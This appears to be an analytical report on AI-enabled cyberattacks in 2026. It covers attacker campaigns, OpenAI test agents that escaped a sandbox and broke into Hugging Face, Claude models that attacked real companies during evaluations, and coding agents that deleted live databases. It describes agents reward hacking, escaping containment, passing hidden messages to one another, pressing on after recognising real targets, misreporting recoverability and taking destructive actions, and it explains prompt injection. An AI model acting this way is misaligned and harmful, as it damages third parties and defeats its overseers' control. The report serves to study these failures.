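The activist's campaign may weaken the claim that Google's May case was a first. In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs a large share of the world's websites. The exploit worked against at least four sites, while the one Google intercepted has no confirmed victims. Neither company's account gives dates exact enough to show which came first.

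Several attackers also stole access to AI. ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks for about three weeks using a key taken from one victim, and the activist worked for a month with only stolen keys. This activity appears under the legitimate customer's name. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to access the model failed.

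Anthropic's five cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. GTG-20006 matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The best example is the activist, who got into 14 organisations alone. But this person also built specialised scanning software, and nobody knows how well they would have done without AI. The cases are good evidence that AI lets a few capable people do the work of many, but weaker evidence that it turns beginners into hackers.

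These cases are also not typical, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of the accounts. The mildest form of AI involvement thus seems to have been the most widespread, although some of those accounts may also have used agents.

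The attackers in the September report's hacking cases all used weaker models than Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable. The best models' high scores on exploit benchmarks therefore cannot explain the harm so far, most of which came from familiar methods such as using stolen passwords, phishing and attacking unpatched machines.

### exploit_agent, CAIRN and PentAGI

exploit_agent, which Google reported on 16 November, could use several models, some from commercial providers and some running on the attackers' own hardware. Riley reports that the exposed server where investigators found it also held data from victims and scripts for the later stages of an attack, including one that removed the back doors of rival attackers.

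Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on n-days than to hunt for zero-days. A patch gives the model a limited amount of code to examine, whereas the search for an unknown flaw has no obvious end.

Otto explains that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. Google named no group or state. The comments are evidence of what language the person who wrote or set up the system speaks, but not of who that person works for. One comment is an instruction to the user on where to enter the access keys, so somebody had to prepare the system.

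Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that exploit_agent was the first case her team had identified of an attacker automating all three stages: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the report, more cautiously called the result an "attempted break-in". exploit_agent used AI to the same degree as GTG-1002, but it needed no human approval before exploitation.

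The victim data on the server suggest that some attempts succeeded, but Google did not say how many. Press accounts of its report also give no figure for how many patches the system turned into working exploits. In a related case, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of PHP, a language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October. Otto reports that most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated. exploit_agent may produce working exploits more often, but there is no public evidence either way.

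Google also reported that attackers used two freely available multi-agent systems for penetration testing. One attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. According to Riley, the software automated separate steps of an attack in both cases, so people probably had to do more than they did with exploit_agent. Scanning alone does not breach a system, and no damage has been confirmed in the PentAGI case.

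These two systems matter mainly because anyone can download them. In 2025, GTG-1002 had to build its own software to coordinate Claude. By September 2026, Anthropic had found both GTG-50020 and the French-speaking activist using PentAGI or similar public systems that did much of the same job.

Google says autonomous tools leave conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to detect for now. This is consistent with Irregular's tests of how well models evade defences.

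### Attacks that nobody sees

The finding about noise is biased because investigators are more likely to notice noisy attacks. Suppose attackers run 100 autonomous systems, half of them noisy and half quiet, and investigators find 40% of the noisy ones but only 4% of the quiet ones. They will know of 22 systems, 20 of them noisy, and may conclude that about nine in ten are easy to detect, when only half are. Nobody knows the real proportions, but this bias can only make the systems seem noisier than they are.

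The known cases also come disproportionately from attackers who made mistakes. exploit_agent's operator and the PaperCut attacker each left a server exposed, and GTG-1002 used the service of a company that monitors its customers. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own hardware would have avoided these mistakes. Such a group may not exist yet, but if it does, exposed servers and company monitoring are unlikely to reveal it.

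Each company sees a different part of an attack. Anthropic can read what an attacker asks Claude to do, but it cannot see work done with other models and may not learn what happened to the stolen data. GreyNoise watches servers and network traffic, so it can count break-ins but often cannot determine their consequences. Google combines its monitoring of Gemini with investigations at victims' offices, but it could not identify the model behind the May exploit. None of them can estimate what share of all attacks involves AI.

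Most of these companies also have something to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's November findings together with a security product. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber sell protection against attacks like the one on PaperCut. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 ends by arguing that the abilities the attackers misused make Claude crucial for defence. An AI company has little reason to invent a story in which criminals misuse its product for weeks, but it has more reason to stress how capable the product was.

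The PaperCut campaign is the best-supported case, because two companies investigated it separately and agree on the server, the dates and the flaws. They describe the AI's role differently, though. GreyNoise writes of hundreds of AI agents, while Blackpoint describes a program that could process up to 200 targets at once, with an AI improving it between rounds. Both may be describing the same activity, but a program running 200 tasks in parallel is different from 200 agents making decisions.

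### What companies mean by "autonomous"

Companies call attacks "autonomous" even though humans control them to quite different degrees. The main cases are easier to tell apart by three decisions than by that word.

| Decision | GTG-1002 | PaperCut campaign | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to attack | People | A person set the rules, and software built the lists | Probably a person |
| Whether to go ahead with a break-in | People | No known approval for each victim | Nobody |
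| What to do with the access | People | Unknown | Not disclosed |

Anthropic calls Claude's work on exploits autonomous even though a person had to authorise the use of those exploits. Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" is stricter, but it covers only the steps from a patch to an intrusion, not the choice of French websites or any plan for making money. On Recorded Future's scale, exploit_agent comes closer than any earlier case to the fifth and highest level, a campaign that agents manage from end to end. To place it there, Google would have to show that the system also chose its victims and decided what to do after breaking in.

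## How did AI models under test break into real companies?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's broke into three organisations that it has not named. Unlike the people behind exploit_agent, neither company wanted its models to break into other organisations. The models found the victims themselves while trying to complete their tests.

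### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

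The company therefore relied heavily on the sandbox. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a shared internal service that did have one. The agents got past the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

Agents had been testing its limits since the spring. OpenAI gave the following dates in a technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
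|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training receives a task that it cannot complete without the internet, and tries to get round the restriction. |
| 12–13 May | Agents that are supposed to work separately start leaving messages for one another. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 26 June | Agents running ExploitGym gain administrator control of the shared service. |
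| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. After a second alert, OpenAI discovers the compromise and takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests on a repaired service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
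| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility. |

The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, recognised that agents were using the service to exchange messages and get around the network's limits. They advised letting the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why in its account. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later and had to decide whether to restart the tests did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

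Before restarting, OpenAI removed shared credentials, blocked the route it had discovered and told the software's maker about the flaw. Fixing one flaw was a weak response, because the agents had already shown that they would look for a way out and could find flaws nobody knew about. Within about a day of the restart, they found another way out.

### Inside Hugging Face

Starting on Saturday 11 July, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By Monday they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. They also took private data, including a 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, the benchmark on triggering known flaws. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol made some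 of the data public by copying rows from a private dataset into a public one.

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents and found that most of them "went nowhere". The Decoder reports that the attack lasted two and a half days, an average of about five actions a minute. The Toronto worm also relied on repeated attempts, but Hugging Face was a working company with a security team.

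The damage could have been much worse, because a criminal with the same access would have had no reason to be as careful as the agents were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and the company verified that its published software was clean. The agents modified one private code repository, but none of the changes reached the live service. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it used a cloud command that could destroy something, it only simulated the command.

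Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and advise its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI's agents had been running with reduced safeguards, but the commercial models that Hugging Face tried to use in its investigation refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware, which completed in hours work that would usually take days.

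In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It had seen no evidence of broader harm to those services or their other customers.

### A call about stolen credentials

The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI, which was a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

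OpenAI eventually found the answer through an alert about a separate attack, on OpenAI itself. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so because its intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

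Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack on its own, since its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. By then it had reported the break-in to the FBI, according to The Decoder. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

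OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of making the connection, but a full explanation took another five weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Two days later Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

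OpenAI also let outside investigators work at its offices for six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had coordinated and tried to mislead the test's scoring. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

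The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's response. Hugging Face's records are a second source on the damage, but OpenAI is the only source for the warnings in May and June. These admissions are probably true, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but they may be incomplete.

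### Why the agents kept going

In July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gives a more complicated explanation.

Many of the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Most of them had already obtained the secret flag for their task by cheating. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and knew its rule that a flag counts only if it comes from the assigned flaw. The agents concluded that a stolen flag might not count, and many kept working on Hugging Face for days after they had one. Greenblatt found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

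OpenAI's own version of the test did not apply the rule. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join in. OpenAI had given very persistent agents tasks that might have no solution, without teaching them well enough to stop and report the problem.

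Training had made this worse. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. Some attempts had succeeded and earned rewards, so OpenAI had been reinforcing the behavior without noticing.

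At least some of the agents understood the situation. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then carried on when a fellow agent gave it permission it had no authority to give. Others called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Agents with the same training could either join the attack or refuse, so neither the difficulty of the test nor the flaws in the sandbox can fully explain the behaviour.

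### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. The review may have missed other cases.

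All six runs used capture-the-flag exercises against fictional organisations. They took place in, or in contact with, test environments provided by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But the connection was on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude could get out without exploiting an unknown flaw.

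The most serious incident involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company whose name happened to match a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.

Claude Mythos 5 caused harm less directly. It published a malicious software package in a public registry, which it treated as part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was an automatic scanner at a security company about which Claude had no earlier information. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic counts one affected organisation in this incident and does not say who owned the other 14 systems, so three may be a low estimate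 of how many organisations ran Claude's code.

In the last incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, so at least one went undiscovered for about three months. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third. The models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and the two organisations would probably also have missed a criminal who used them.

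### When the targets began to look real

The three Claude models responded differently to signs that they had left the simulation.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In all four runs, it recognised that the target was real. | It continued the attack every time. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it. | It published the package and used the stolen credentials. |
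| Research model, the newest of the three | Late in the run, it realised that the company was real. | It stopped without anyone telling it to. |

Mythos 5's reasoning shows how a false instruction can distort a model's judgement. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet must be fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A model's training data end months before anyone uses it, so they may not indicate the current year. Anthropic had also assured Mythos 5 that the whole environment was simulated.

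Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more testing to be confident. That caution is justified because each model faced a different exercise, and two of them appear in only one run. The research model also had a plain clue that its target was real, since the hacked application belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 might have stopped after a clue that plain. And the newest model stopped only after it had broken into a real company, which Anthropic acknowledges was later than it would want.

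Anthropic also makes Opus 4.7's behaviour sound slightly better than the evidence supports. It says that when Claude recognised a system as real, Claude kept going because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's description of the four runs mentions this reasoning in only two. In the other two, Claude recognised that the company was real and continued, and Anthropic gives no separate explanation.

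### What the operators did and failed to do

Both companies had reduced their safeguards on purpose, which made everything else about the tests more important.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked it directly, but left agents a shared service that could reach the internet | Left it on by mistake and did not check it |
| Instructions | Set some tasks that no model had solved, without training agents well enough to give up safely | Told Claude that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look |
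| Safeguards | Reduced refusals and left out filters | Left out filters and monitoring against misuse, but kept the models' safety training |
| Monitoring | Received network alerts, but did not run its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on these tests | Did not review logs and transcripts closely enough to notice the break-ins |
| Warnings | Let the run continue on 27 June and restarted tests on 7 July | Noticed none before the review in July |
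| Discovery | Connected its agents to the break-in a week after it ended | Found the earliest break-in after about three months |
| Response | Took the shared service offline after the second alert, but began stopping ExploitGym only on 19 July, the day of the third | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review |

OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved these monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so they might do less well on something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after an alert on 27 June.

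Anthropic's failure was simpler. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have revealed the problem before the first run. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly listed which systems it was allowed to attack.

### Models or operators?

People disagreed about OpenAI's case from the start. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick (2026) wrote that some people were impressed by what the models could do, others were frightened by it, and the rest thought OpenAI had simply done a poor job of containing them. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, for example, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

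Klonick mostly agrees with the last group. She argues that OpenAI's announcement presented the company's own control failure as proof of how powerful its models were, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". In her view, the incident revealed a company that disabled its safeguards and misconfigured its containment without outside oversight. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, likewise advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it.

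This criticism of the first announcement was fair. OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models, but did not mention the warnings in May and June. Klonick was writing four weeks before the technical report, and OpenAI's conduct was worse than she knew, because the company had seen its agents misbehave for weeks and had restarted the tests anyway. But outside investigators have also confirmed that hundreds of agents joined the attack, and the agents had to discover several unknown flaws to get that far. Klonick's conclusion that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" therefore describes Anthropic's case much better than OpenAI's.

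Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its incidents and OpenAI's. It considers its own closer to a "harness and operational failure", meaning a fault in the test's software and organisation, than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It points out that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, while Claude used an open connection and had reason to believe its targets were fictional. It adds that it found the incidents through its own review.

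The first two of these differences are real and important. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox has done something its developers clearly did not want, whereas an agent that attacks a target after being told that every target is simulated has mostly followed instructions. The last difference is less impressive, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins that had been in its records since April. The distinction also does not fit Opus 4.7 very well, because a faulty set-up can explain how a model came to attack a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

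OpenAI now blames both its models and itself. Its August account lists the models' misaligned behaviour, the missing safeguards and its own weak response to early warnings. This is more convincing than either explanation alone, because the models would not have reached Hugging Face if the sandbox had been secure or if they had respected the limits of their task.

Even if the model is to blame, OpenAI still bears some responsibility, because it trained the research model to be persistent and rewarded some of its cheating. The behaviour resulted partly from those decisions, even though nobody intended it.

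OpenAI's technical report is less convincing when it attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. All three had appeared in OpenAI's training runs in May, with no link to ExploitGym, so the company should have expected this behaviour by July. The behaviour was also not confined to one model. On 19 July, agents running a different research model, from the same family as the later Astra, regained administrator control of the shared service by using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

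Some observers worry that a focus on OpenAI's mistakes makes the incident seem easier to prevent than it was. The technology newsletter Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

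OpenAI's later experiments support that view, but they also show how much depends on the operator. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions it uses for ordinary customers, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could have had much of that protection in July. Yet a hundredfold drop from the 700 agents that joined the attack would still leave seven. The real number might be lower because the agents encouraged one another, but a single agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

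## How do ordinary careless deployments cause harm?

Careless deployments usually cause harm without any hacking. A company gives an agent an ordinary job, such as repairing a program, and the agent does damage with access that somebody gave it or left within reach. In the best-known cases, the agent deleted a live database. Two of the owners were first told that their data could not be recovered, but later got it back.

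### Five common mistakes

Imagine a shop that asks an agent to clear out an old test copy of its customer database. The shop can go wrong in several ways:

- Too much access: the agent has a password for every database the shop owns, although the job involves only one.
- No separation between test and live systems: the agent can reach the live database from the test environment and confuses the two.
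- No confirmation: the deletion takes effect at once, without a person's approval or a waiting period.
- No working backup: the only copy is on the same disk, or nobody has ever tried to restore it.
- No review: the agent also writes code for the shop's website, and the shop releases it before anyone has read it.

The first four often occur together, and avoiding any one of them might save the customer data. A tired employee can also delete the wrong database, but agents work faster and take more actions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, which would leave someone little time to stop it. Rare errors also add up. If an agent makes one destructive mistake in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 200 tasks a day can expect one about every 50 days.

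Unreviewed code usually causes harm later. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a flaw in released code can remain until an attacker finds it. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious flaw, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and reviewers catch 80% of those flaws. A team that releases 50 reviewed changes a month would let through an average of one serious flaw every ten months. If an agent triples the number of changes and nobody reviews them, the team would let through 15 in the same period. The increase comes only from the larger volume and the missing review.

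### Replit, July 2025

The Replit platform lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had worked with the agent for nine days when it deleted his app's database of executives' contacts, according to a press account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them. These rules were only text that the model could fail to follow. Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one, so a mistake during development could destroy live data.

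The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the options. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the platform had backups that users could restore with one click. If so, Lemkin had a usable backup, and his problem was the agent's bad advice about whether he could restore it.

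Much of the attention went to the agent's explanation, which said it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false account of its behaviour, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The lack of separation between the two databases better explains how a mistake reached live data. Masad announced that Replit would separate them automatically, improve rollbacks and add a mode for planning changes without making them. He also offered Lemkin a refund.

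### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that on 24 April 2026 the programming agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the company's cloud host, Railway (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*).

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the deletion. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. On the user's computer it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, which was valid for everything in the Railway account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project, but admits that its design made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Anyone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had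 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted it immediately.

Crane also blamed these arrangements more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He objected that Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and that the broad permissions let an error in a test environment reach the live one. Railway gives a slightly different explanation, saying that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that it also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

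Railway initially indicated that it could not recover PocketOS's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Railway restored the database within days and says PocketOS has all its data back. It now delays all such deletions by 48 hours and has added a delay for backups.

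Another developer lost data that backups could only partly restore. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5, which had unrestricted rights, had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one.

### When the company says it was not the AI

In December 2025, a system in Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter and counted at least two outages that month involving Amazon's AI tools.

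Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim about a second event "entirely false".

The accounts of the first event conflict less than Amazon's wording suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but argues that the same wrong permissions could have caused the same trouble with any tool or none. That may be true, but giving an agent too much access is one of the most common forms of careless deployment, so "user error" and "an AI agent did it" can both be correct. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

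Accounts of a Swedish case conflict. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Aftonbladet estimated the loss at hundreds of days of work (Euronews, 2026, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*). The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the series again, and the launch has moved from November to 2027. TV4 says that a backup failed, and a working one would have prevented most of the delay, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

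### Letting strangers give instructions

Carelessness can also help an attacker. Many agents read text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and documents. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that text. The model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's words through the same channel, and may follow the wrong ones. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password, because the agent already has access.

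The damage depends on what the owner lets the agent do. If it can only summarise emails, the worst result may be a false summary. If it can also open private files and send messages, it might send the files to the attacker.

In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even if the user clicked on nothing in the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

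*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists cases from real use. In May 2026, an outsider reportedly sent a message that got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The same month, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden text meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. The outsider took the tokens deliberately, but someone else had let messages from the public reach a bot that could move money.

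### How common are accidents beside malicious uses?

The answer depends on the collection of incidents examined. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of almost any harm involving AI. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews sorted the database's 346 cases from 2025 and found that 179 involved deepfakes. Deception was more common than technical faults or accidents.

Between May and July 2026, the database gained 148 entries, including 27 on scams and 25 on political influence operations. Only 11 were grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, six involved an attacker or a criminal, two happened while AI developers were testing models, and three were accidents or errors in ordinary use. In one of the three, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop.

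Accidents look much more common in Kumar and colleagues' registry, which leaves out deepfakes. It covers 487 events that became public between 2022 and September 2026 and involved AI agents or similar systems.

| Type of event | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
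| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In the registry, failures without an attacker did harm in 87 cases, almost as many as attacks did. Not all 87 were careless deployments, because the registry also includes autonomous physical machines, and a system can fail even when its operator has taken reasonable care. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, about twice as many as the registry. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in a high count, though a different definition could also explain the gap.

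The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,720 entries in December 2026. It includes both events that caused harm and events that might lead to harm. One recent entry is about a journalist who let an agent manage personal tasks for a month, which caused no direct harm.

### Why the counts are not rates

We can't calculate an accident rate from these collections because none of them includes a total to divide by, such as the number of agents deployed or tasks done. Eighty-seven harmful failures would be alarming among 1,000 deployed agents but hardly noticeable among ten million.

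The counts are also incomplete, and some kinds of event are more likely to be missing than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record the event and report it, and then the report must be found and judged relevant to the database. In an invented example, a deepfake scam has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an accident inside a company has a 50% chance, so about 53% of the scams and 1.6% of the accidents would reach the database. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 scams for every accident.

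The real percentages are unknown, but public reports probably do underrepresent careless deployments relative to scams. A scam victim has reason to complain in public, while a company that has deleted its own files may prefer to keep quiet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only public reports and voluntary submissions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies.

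An editor's choices can also strongly affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton searched for older incidents in Kosovo, and 14 of the 25 new entries on influence operations come from there. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur.

Trends in incident counts are also unreliable. Atherton reported that the AI Incident Database added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, and it added 148 between May and July. Part of that increase came from processing old reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem.

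Event counts also don't show how large each event was. Kumar and colleagues record a whole campaign as one event, however many victims it has, so the PaperCut attacks, which breached at least 440 servers, would count the same as the deletion at PocketOS.

Individual entries can be wrong as well. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models classify the news and write the summaries, and that the OECD does not verify the articles. The software writes each summary when it adds an event, normally within a few days, so the summary can easily leave out a later recovery.

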